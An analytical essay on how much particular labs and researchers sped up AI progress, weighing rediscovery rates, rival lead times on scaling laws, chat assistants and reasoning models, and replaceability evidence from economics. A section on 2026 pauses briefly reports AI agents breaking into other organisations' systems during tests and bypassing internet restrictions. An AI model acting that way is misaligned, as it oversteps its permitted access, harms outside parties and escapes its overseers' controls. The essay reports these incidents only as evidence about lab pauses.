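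Wentworth's main exception is Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending information. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about 20 years earlier, and Wentworth thinks nobody else made significant progress towards the central ideas between their work and Shannon's. He also knows of no new tool, data or demand that made the work possible only in Shannon's time. He concludes that without Shannon, the ideas would probably have taken decades more to discover.

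A 20-year gap is good evidence against a high rediscovery rate. If λ had been 0.5 a year, the chance of such a gap would have been less than one in 20,000. The gap is weaker evidence that the wait would have lasted decades more. At a constant 0.1 a year, about 14% of discoveries would stay unmade for 20 years by luck alone, and anyone who searches history for long gaps will find them. At that rate, the average remaining wait after 20 years would still have been ten years.

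Others have questioned whether Shannon was so far ahead. Alan Turing had already invented a logarithmic unit for the weight of evidence. One reader considered this close to information theory, but another replied that it was only a small part of what Shannon did. Another suggestion is that Shannon did alone what usually takes five to ten people five to 20 years. In that case, different parts of his theory would have arrived at different times without him, so no single date would describe the delay.

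Wentworth has also tentatively proposed special relativity, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics long before Einstein explained what it meant. But Einstein later wrote that the theory had been "ripe for discovery in 1905", and he credited both men with important steps towards it. General relativity may be a better candidate, because the two people who came closest to it, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were arguably following Einstein's work.

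Wentworth's evidence for a short wait also has problems. He argues that since two people invented calculus at around the same time, it would be surprising if nobody else was close. One critic doubted that more than about five people alive at the time could have invented it. With so few candidates, removing both Newton and Leibniz might have caused a much longer delay than removing only one of them.

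A short gap after a prerequisite can also be misleading. OpenAI published InstructGPT less than two years after GPT-3, which by Wentworth's test suggests that the work was about to happen anyway. But the gap was short because OpenAI's language-model team had been preparing for the work since 2018 and was ready when a good enough model arrived. It doesn't show that any other team was ready.

Confirming that a discovery had no rival is even harder, because possible rivals stop looking once it is public. Even if all the leading specialists said they had not been close, they might be saying so out of courtesy, and they could not know what their students would have found a year later. The clearest test would be a lost result that everyone recognised as a major advance when it turned up decades later.

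Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance come close to this. He published them in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until several scientists arrived at the same laws around 1900. Several rediscoveries so close together, after more than thirty years without one, would be a strange coincidence if the rediscovery rate had been constant. Mendel was a generation ahead of any rival, but so few people used his work in the meantime that genetics would probably have begun at about the same time without him.

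## How far behind the rival AI laboratories were

People who estimate replaceability in AI often look at lead times, which are evidence from the field itself rather than from the history of older sciences. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took about four months to catch up with an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model. That gap does not by itself show that the world would have had such a model only four months later without OpenAI.

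The estimated acceleration depends heavily on which gap the estimator picks. Since early 2024, the best AI model has typically kept its lead for about seven weeks, but GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year. If these leads were waiting times and p were 0.1, the seven-week lead would imply an acceleration of five days, and GPT-4's lead would imply about five weeks.

A laboratory's lead over its rivals equals the time the world would have waited for the same work without it only if the rivals would have acted the same way in its absence. In practice, rivals watch the leader closely, which can change what they do.

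### What followers get from the leader

Once one laboratory has shown that an idea works, a manager at a rival who would not have risked a year's computing budget on it may approve it. The rivals can also read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their own models on its model's answers, a shortcut known as distillation. The leader's success attracts investors too, and some of them fund the rivals.

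All of this makes the lead time shorter than the wait. Suppose a rival has a rate of 0.5 a year of taking up an idea by itself, so that it starts after 24 months on average, and then needs 12 months to make the idea work. The waiting time is 36 months. Now suppose that a leader publishes first. The rival starts at once, and the leader's paper halves the work, so it finishes in six months. An estimator who used the lead time here would get a sixth of the right answer. (These are made-up numbers.)

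Gaps between release dates can also overstate how far behind a rival was. The rival may already have had a similar system and kept it private, or it may have given up when another laboratory finished first, leaving no release to compare. To correct for this, an estimator needs to know when each laboratory started and finished its work, but laboratories usually disclose only the publication date.

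### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a network's errors will fall as developers give it more parameters, data or computing power. OpenAI decided to build very large models partly because of such formulas, but it was not the first to find one.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, measured how errors fell with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same percentage. For models that predict the next word, the cut was about 4%. Better network designs lowered the error overall but did not increase the percentage cut from each doubling. The team suggested using these trends to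 decide how much data and computing power to buy.

Twenty-five months later, in January 2020, OpenAI published its own version, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found power laws for model size, data and computing power in transformers, a newer design than the networks Baidu had used for language. They also advised that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to large models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020.

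OpenAI's team called Baidu's paper "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, may also have brought some of the idea from Baidu, though how much is unknown. He had earlier been first author of a Baidu paper on speech recognition, which Hestness and colleagues cite as an earlier case of power-law gains from data.

In September 2019, a third group, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, published a formula that predicted error from both data and model size. Kaplan and colleagues write that it appeared after they had finished their own work. If so, OpenAI had its main results at least three months before it published them, and the two groups probably worked independently of each other. Neither group was independent of Baidu, since Rosenfeld also names the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work in his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*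 (2021).

Without OpenAI's paper, the field would still have had a formula of roughly this kind, but not the advice on how to spend a computing budget, which no one else is known to have been about to offer. That advice was also partly wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by DeepMind's Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, found that developers should increase model size and data about equally. Someone who worked out the advice later might have got this right the first time.

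The Baidu paper is better evidence about how slowly laboratories act on a result. Anyone could read in 2017 that larger models and more data would predictably reduce errors, yet neither Baidu nor any other company built something like GPT-3 in the next two years. This fits Conjecture's argument that a useful idea can go unused for a long time. But Baidu had tested older networks, and the small exponents it found could also have discouraged readers, because they meant language models would need far more data to improve much.

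### Models the size of GPT-3

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates GPT-3 to 28 May 2020. The first published model of similar size was PanGu-α, from the Chinese company Huawei, 11 months later. It had up to 200 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but Huawei trained the largest version on far less text. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, in August 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a 530-billion-parameter model that October, and DeepMind described its 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December.

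DeepMind published Gopher more than 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but it had trained the model in November and December 2020, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021). DeepMind therefore had a model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI's paper, and kept it private for a year. The gap between the two training runs was longer than seven months, because OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 some time before publishing.

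DeepMind, Huawei and AI21 all had the GPT-3 paper to work from. It described the model's design and training text and, above all, provided evidence that a model of this size could do new tasks from a few examples. DeepMind may have planned a very large model before it saw the paper, but outsiders do not know when it decided to build one.

The size of earlier models gives a rough idea of how fast rivals were scaling up. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion later that year, Google reached 11 billion in October, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020. That is an elevenfold increase in a year, and OpenAI built only the first of these models. If rivals had kept up this pace, one of them would have passed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 came out.

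There are reasons to think the rival laboratories would have been slower. A model with ten times as many parameters costs at least ten times as much to train on the same text, and before GPT-3 there was little sign that anyone would recoup the expense. Part of the growth in model size was also a response to GPT-2. An estimator who removes only GPT-3 might reasonably assume a wait of eight months to two years. Removing OpenAI altogether also removes GPT-2 and the 2020 scaling paper, which leaves the trend without a clear starting point.

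### Chat assistants

When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, at least three other laboratories already had an assistant.

| Assistant | Developer | First described | Available to outside users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard |
| Claude's forerunner | Anthropic | December 2021 | March 2023, as Claude |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Never |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | November 2022 |

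Judging by when most people could use them, Anthropic was 15 weeks behind OpenAI and Google was 16. But Anthropic wrote in its *Core views on AI safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That was at least five months before ChatGPT. Anthropic described its use of RLHF in an April 2022 paper, so the public delay was a decision about release and had little to do with whether Anthropic could build an assistant. (Google also let small groups try LaMDA from August 2022.)

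If OpenAI had only held ChatGPT back, Anthropic would probably have replaced it quickly. We can infer much less from Anthropic about a world without OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had learned to build such models at OpenAI. Anthropic's reasons for waiting to release Claude also depended on OpenAI. It began offering Claude once ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available systems, so without ChatGPT it might have kept Claude private for longer.

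DeepMind's work affects Habryka's argument more directly, because he believed that no capabilities laboratory apart from Anthropic had built an RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In March 2022, Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described a version of Gopher that they had trained with RLHF to support its answers with quotations. In September, ten weeks before ChatGPT, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to be more helpful and to follow a list of rules more reliably, such as not giving medical advice.

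If DeepMind counts as a rival, the first outside pipeline appeared 22 months after GPT-3. That would fit a rediscovery rate of about 0.55 a year, but one case is also compatible with rates several times higher or lower. Habryka could reply that DeepMind was hardly independent, since Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, co-wrote both DeepMind papers.

LaMDA was the most independent of the three. Google had been developing chatbots since at least 2020, when it described an earlier one called Meena. *LaMDA* (2022), by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues, explains how they paid people to rate the model's replies for quality and safety, then trained it to score its own candidate replies and pick the best. Google had therefore found a way to use human ratings without reinforcement learning, but it was unwilling to let everybody use the result. Two of LaMDA's main developers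 left and opened a chatbot service, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022. It attracted many users, but it offered role-play with invented characters and drew far less reaction than ChatGPT.

Meta's experience offers some evidence of how long a laboratory needed once it knew that chatbots could succeed. Meta, which had not grown out of OpenAI, published Llama 2-Chat, a chat model trained with RLHF, on 18 July 2023, seven and a half months after ChatGPT. According to its documentation, Meta trained the Llama 2 models between January and July and collected more than a million human comparisons for the chat version. This timing roughly matches Branwen's view that six months was a short time to build a pipeline.

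Meta's speed supports Christiano's claim that others would have done RLHF once it mattered. But Meta also had InstructGPT's published recipe, and ChatGPT had just shown that the work would pay. To estimate the delay in a world without OpenAI, we would have to add the time until some other company risked releasing a general-purpose chatbot. Google's behaviour suggests that this could have been the longest part of the delay.

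### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning and that they improved with both more training and more time to think. It gave few other details and hid the full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model within ten weeks, and the Chinese company Alibaba followed eight days later. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day.

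The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, which lets us compare R1 with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI gives o1-preview 135.8, R1 139.7 and the full version of o1, which it dates to December 2024, 142.7. DeepSeek had therefore passed OpenAI's first reasoning models after 130 days but had not yet matched the full o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it in March 2025.

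DeepSeek did a good deal of the work itself. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, it published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical problems. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described a version called R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards for correct answers and a fixed format, without first being trained on any examples of reasoning. DeepSeek also listed methods that had failed, including a search technique borrowed from game-playing programs and a reward for each step of the reasoning. A team that knew OpenAI's method would have had less reason to try these. Moonshot also reported good results without either technique.

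Both companies did learn from OpenAI that this kind of training worked at scale. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that o1 was the first to improve performance by lengthening the chain of reasoning. If o1's release prompted both teams to concentrate on the same problem, we would expect them to finish at about the same time, whether or not they would have started without it. The same-day release of R1 and k1.5 is therefore not strong evidence that the discovery was inevitable.

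In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on those outputs, though the web pages it collected might include text that OpenAI's models had written. Users never saw o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it from o1's answers.

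OpenAI's head start may have been longer than the gap between release dates. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff thought was a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning. If that project led to o1, OpenAI had the beginnings of the method at least ten months before it announced o1. DeepSeek's four-month lag would then mostly measure how quickly it could follow an announcement, and its February 2024 paper would be better evidence of what it might have done alone.

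### Leads since GPT-4

Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee measured how long each model stayed at the top of the index and found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it on 29 February 2024. Among the 17 models that led after that, up to June 2026, the longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

Seven weeks is not the time a rival needs to catch up, because a model also loses the lead when its own developer releases a better one. In Epoch AI's dated table, the leading model changed 17 times between GPT-4 and June 2026, and in eight of those cases one OpenAI model replaced another. After GPT-4's long lead ended, OpenAI as a company had three separate leads of about six months or more.

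The same table shows how long it took for any other laboratory to match the score of an OpenAI model:

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to match its score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
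| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

Three to four months is therefore a better summary of recent lead times over OpenAI than seven weeks. The individual figures are less exact than they look. A model called Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3 after only 84 days, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. (Epoch's editions also differ by a few days on some release dates, which is why o1's lead appears as both 98 and 104 days.)

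Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up when it was no longer significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year.

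Even these estimates may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best models. The gap between countries is similar, with Epoch AI estimating that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, within a range of four to 14 months.

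In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

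The longer gap comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a Claude model from the previous November. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. It also warns that the results do not apply to other skills, and do not show that open-weight developers will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

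Open-weight lags are a poor measure of λ, though they matter a lot to people preparing for misuse. The next company to reach a new capability is usually another closed laboratory. Open-weight developers have also often had months in which they could study what the leaders' models can do and train on their outputs.

### Why recent gaps say little about 2018–2022

Most arguments about acceleration concern the years when OpenAI was developing RLHF and GPT-3. Far fewer groups were trying to build such systems then, so k was much smaller.

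The number of developers that match a leading model within a year has grown quickly, according to Epoch AI's scores. A year after GPT-4's release, Anthropic was the only other developer in Epoch's table with a model that matched it. By early August 2026, not quite a year after GPT-5's release, nine other developers had matched GPT-5. This comparison is partly circular, since shorter lags always mean that more companies catch up within a year. Still, removing one company today would leave many more candidates to take its place than it would have a year after GPT-4.

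But if OpenAI had never existed, most of those nine would be doubtful replacements for it. DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Thinking Machines were all founded after ChatGPT was released. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI. The other four, Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company Z.ai, have all had OpenAI's papers and products to learn from.

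The companies also have more reason to move quickly. In 2018, a manager at Google could reasonably doubt that a giant language model would earn back its cost. By 2026, the leading companies were earning billions from such models and spending far more on chips, so a rival that falls behind stands to lose a lot. Both k and the chance h that each rival succeeds in a given year have therefore risen.

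For work on RLHF in 2017 or on very large models in 2020, gaps from those years are better evidence than later ones, though there are few of them. They include the 25 months between Baidu's scaling paper and OpenAI's, the seven months or more between GPT-3 and Gopher, and the 22 months between GPT-3 and DeepMind's first RLHF paper on a large model. Even GPT-4's 352-day lead comes from a time when ChatGPT had already set off a race. Using a seven-week lead from 2025 to argue that the 2017 RLHF paper hardly mattered assumes that the field was as crowded in 2017 as it is now.

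### The pauses of 2026

When a leading laboratory stops work, its rivals' response can show whether they would have done that work instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October,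 according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Rivals appear to have filled the gap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it scored higher than OpenAI's best released model on an index of test results compiled by Artificial Analysis. Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September.

The timing makes it very unlikely that either company was responding to the September pause. Anthropic released its model a few days before OpenAI announced the pause, and Google must have begun training Gemini 4 long before. A new model has taken the top of Epoch's index about every seven weeks, so we would expect one around then anyway. Anthropic had also slowed some of its own work that summer, and Meta had delayed a model for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over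 Safety Concerns* (2026). These slowdowns make it harder to estimate the effect of removing one laboratory, because the others would ideally be working as normal.

A pause also removes much less than the counterfactuals in most estimates do. OpenAI's earlier models stayed on sale and its papers public, so its rivals kept nearly everything they had learned from it.

We may eventually learn more from GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had built it and had a month in mind for its release. If a rival releases an equally capable model in December, the public will have waited about two months longer for that level of ability than OpenAI had planned. To make that comparison, outsiders would need to know how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was, but OpenAI has not released it for them to test.

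## Whether other researchers could have filled the places

When a researcher turns down a job at an AI laboratory, the laboratory usually offers it to somebody else. How much the work suffers depends on whether that person is nearly as good or much worse. They may also give up other useful work to take the job. Sometimes nobody suitable applies and the job stays unfilled.

Let r be the fraction of a missing person's contribution that others make up. Removing the person changes nothing if r is 1, and the field loses the whole contribution if r is 0.

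### Replaceability as career advice

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do good, made replaceability one of its main ideas when it started. Its early article *The replaceability effect* considered whether an altruist could become an investment banker, assuming for argument's sake that banking does harm. Many people want such jobs, so if the altruist declined, someone else would do much the same harm. The altruist might donate half of a banker's income, whereas people who spend as much as bankers donate only about 0.4% of what they spend. The article treated differences in ability between the top candidates as too small to matter much.

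The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, made a similar argument. According to a critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, he even held that a well-meaning person could take a very evil job, such as working for the Nazis, and try to do it badly.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours retreated from the strong form of this view in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. It apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and worried that this had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. The article argues that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Employers also often say that hiring is hard, which suggests that the best candidate is a much better fit than the second. The person who would otherwise have got the job works somewhere else, with effects that are hard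 to trace. Replaceability means only that people make less difference than they appear to, so someone in a very harmful job may still do a lot of harm even if their effect is half what it seems.

The argument that "someone else would have taken the job" is a reason to discount a researcher's estimated effect on AI timelines, but it isn't enough to determine by how much. The same is true of the argument that "it would have happened anyway" in the debate about timelines.

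In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn described firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, that hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of places. If a qualified person turns down such a firm, it has one employee fewer, so there may be no discount for replaceability.

For ordinary employers, Kuhn used the standard model of supply and demand. In that model, when one more person enters a job market, total employment in it rises by

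e<sub>d</sub> / (e<sub>s</sub> + e<sub>d</sub>)

e<sub>d</sub> measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and e<sub>s</sub> measures how strongly the number of people who want the work responds to pay. If the two are equal, an extra applicant adds half a job, and r is 0.5. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's post, said an extra applicant usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs, so r is also between 0.2 and 0.8.

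Paul Christiano took part in the same discussion, years before he was asked about ChatGPT. He doubted that r is ever zero, even at a firm like Jane Street, because the standard for being good enough should slowly rise as more people enter finance and fall as they leave. But he thought that many, perhaps most, appeals to replaceability made people's analysis worse.

### Following the chain of hires

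The "Simple Analysis" compares a person only with the next candidate for the job. Todd (2012), who used this name in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, objected that it leaves out later job changes, since the next candidate usually leaves another job to take this one, somebody else then fills that job, and so on down a chain.

The chain matters a great deal for timelines, because a laboratory's next-best candidate probably already works on AI. Suppose a laboratory loses a researcher who contributes 10 units of progress a year. It hires someone who contributes 9 from a rival, the rival hires someone who contributes 7 from a university, and the university hires someone who contributes 4 and used to work in physics. The laboratory has lost only 1 unit, so its managers would put r at 0.9. But the field has lost 6 units, the difference between the person who left and the newcomer from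 physics, so r for the field is 0.4. (This assumes that people contribute the same amount wherever they work.)

*Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that when someone takes a job that a similar candidate would have filled, the main effect may be to add to whatever the displaced candidate does next. If a safety-minded researcher takes a place at OpenAI and the displaced applicant goes to a rival laboratory, the field still gains a researcher.

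OpenAI's alignment team is an example of such a chain. Christiano said in 2021 that he would probably have left OpenAI sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the team. After Christiano left, the team continued under Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 RLHF paper at DeepMind, and OpenAI published InstructGPT the following year. OpenAI filled the same place twice without the work stopping, which is decent evidence that Christiano was replaceable by 2021. But both replacements came from the small group of people who already knew RLHF well, so the example is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without that group.

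### When a leading scientist dies

Estimating r from ordinary resignations is hard because people often leave when their work is going badly. Sudden deaths are unrelated to how promising the work was, so economists have used them to study what happens to the people and fields left behind.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these collaborators with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died. Their data covered 5,267 pairs of eminent scientist and collaborator. After the eminent scientist died, a collaborator's output of papers, weighted by how often the journals are cited, fell by 5–8% on average. The fall became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing.

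If the collaborators had mainly lost the star's labor, output should have fallen much more among the closest ones, but the difference was small and could have been chance. Overlap in subject mattered more. Collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 12% of their output, whether or not they had worked in the same place. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost ideas that nobody else could supply.

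This looks like evidence for a low r, but it covers only people who had worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, also covers researchers who had not. They used the subject keywords of papers to map the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 had worked, and compared those fields with the fields of similar scientists who were still alive.

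After the scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with them published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the field's total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The non-collaborators' papers were also more likely than usual to be among the most highly cited.

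At face value, these counts suggest that r was 1 or more, but they support a high r only for whether the field kept moving. They don't show whether it still produced the star's next discovery. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so they show that other people's work in the field held up, not that somebody replaced the star's. The newcomers also worked differently, taking on the field's main problems but mostly not building on the star's papers, and drawing on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

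The growth among outsiders was also gradual, and by the fifth year it was large enough to offset the collaborators' decline. Five years is a long time in AI, though not in the history of biology. About five years separated the 2017 RLHF paper from ChatGPT.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they did not want to challenge a leader of the field. Few stars appear to have used their control of grants or journals to block outsiders. Christiano worried about having a similar effect on alignment research. In 2021 he listed ways his work might prove harmful, and he ranked as most plausible that he had crowded out people who would have done it better. If he did crowd them out, his absence would have delayed some results and hastened others.

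Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do nearly all the work. Training the largest AI models resembles particle physics in this respect. An outsider with a new idea can enter yeast research on a modest grant, but testing an idea about how to train GPT-3 required access to a similar model. The comparison with biology fits the 2017 paper better, because its experiments used Atari games and simulated robots.

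### When many scientists leave at once

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how these dismissals and Allied bombing during the Second World War affected German and Austrian science departments. He found that losing 10% of a department's scientific talent lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that this loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

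The departments eventually filled the places. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, summarizing Waldinger's earlier work, attribute the lasting decline to hiring weaker scientists afterwards, not to lower productivity among the colleagues who stayed. Losing stars did the most damage because they had attracted other good scientists. Departments therefore lost some of their ability to find good replacements, and r was above zero but well below 1.

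Many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad, so a German department's loss was partly another country's gain and doesn't measure how much the world lost. Similarly, when a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, we can infer almost nothing about timelines from OpenAI's loss.

LSE's summary of the study also cautions that science now depends much more on expensive equipment, so people may matter less relative to machines than they did in the 1930s. That is certainly true of AI. But Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, found that scientists whose laboratories suffered damaging events recovered from losing generic equipment but not from losing equipment and materials they had built up for a particular purpose. By analogy, an AI company with money can eventually buy more chips, but it may take much longer to rebuild its training software or its collection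 of human ratings. A new employee at OpenAI inherits all of these, while a rival company starting the same work has to make its own, so r is likely to be lower when an estimator removes a laboratory than when they remove one of its staff.

The dismissals also let researchers study what a country gains when scientists arrive. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced 26 chemistry professors who escaped to the United States. They divided American chemical patents into 166 technology classes. Émigrés held patents in 60 of these, while the remaining 106 included patents by other German-speaking chemists but none by émigrés. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

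The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields where all dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, wherever they later went. It gave an increase of 71%. They think the first figure was too low because the émigrés did not have first choice of the promising fields. For instance, the chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. But the effect shrank noticeably when they allowed for each field's own trend before the émigrés came, so its exact size is uncertain.

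Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields, and most of those newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working there did not become more productive. The United States evidently had plenty of people capable of such work who were not doing it until the émigrés arrived. A count of capable people can therefore badly overstate how many would have done the work unprompted. (The pattern is not universal, as Borjas and Doran found that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians seems to have displaced some American ones.)

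This study suggests that r can even be negative in the history of AI. If a researcher draws in others who would have stayed out of the field, removing that researcher removes them too. This seems likely for the people who started OpenAI and showed that large language models worked, and much less likely for someone who joined a crowded laboratory in 2025.

### What high pay for AI researchers shows

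In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that the company offered such terms for only a very small number of senior roles, but Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer. Offers this large don't prove that a researcher is nearly irreplaceable, though they may suggest it.

Pay on this scale is good evidence that the company could not easily hire someone equally good for less. It is much weaker evidence that the field would have moved more slowly without that person, because companies also pay for an advantage over their rivals. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $10 billion in profit, and the winner takes all of it. A researcher who raises one company's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $100 million to that company, even if the product would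 have come out on the same day without that researcher.

Pay can also be high when a researcher speeds up progress only slightly. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, someone who finds a way to do the same work with 1% less saves it $100 million. If the computing power devoted to AI doubles every year, a 1% saving moves progress forward by about five days.

High pay also affects r. It draws people into the field from physics, mathematics and finance, which makes it easier to replace researchers who leave later, although someone who switches in 2025 may take years to become as good as the person they replace.

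The departures to Meta are, on their own, a weak test of whether others could have filled the places. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but it must have done most of the work before the researchers left, and they kept working on AI at Meta. We also can't infer from 2025 salaries how scarce such people were in 2017, when far fewer companies wanted to hire them and far fewer people had the skills.

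### From a share of the effort to months

Another way to estimate counterfactual acceleration is to start from the share of the field's total effort that a person or group supplied. This method doesn't require guessing when a rival would have made a particular discovery.

Suppose that monthly progress is proportional to total effort raised to the power β. If β is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If β is 0.5, doubling the effort raises progress by only 41%, because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. Now remove a group that supplied a share s of the effort over T months, and let others replace a fraction r of it. Effort falls to 1 − s(1 − r) of its former level, so the progress that took T months now takes

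T × (1 − s(1 − r))<sup>−β</sup>

The acceleration is the difference between this and T:

A = T × [(1 − s(1 − r))<sup>−β</sup> − 1]

With T = 120 months and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Share of effort (s) | Nobody replaced (r = 0) | Half replaced (r = 0.5) | Four fifths replaced (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 days | 0.9 days | 0.4 days |
| 2% | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |
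| 20% | 14.2 months | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 49.7 months | 18.6 months | 6.5 months |

Christiano guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. If β was 0.5 and nobody would have replaced him, a speed-up of 0.2–0.4% implies he supplied about 0.4–0.8% of the field's effort. If others would have replaced half of his effort, he must have supplied about 0.8–1.6%. This is a large share for one person, but not an absurd one for someone who placed himself among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI.

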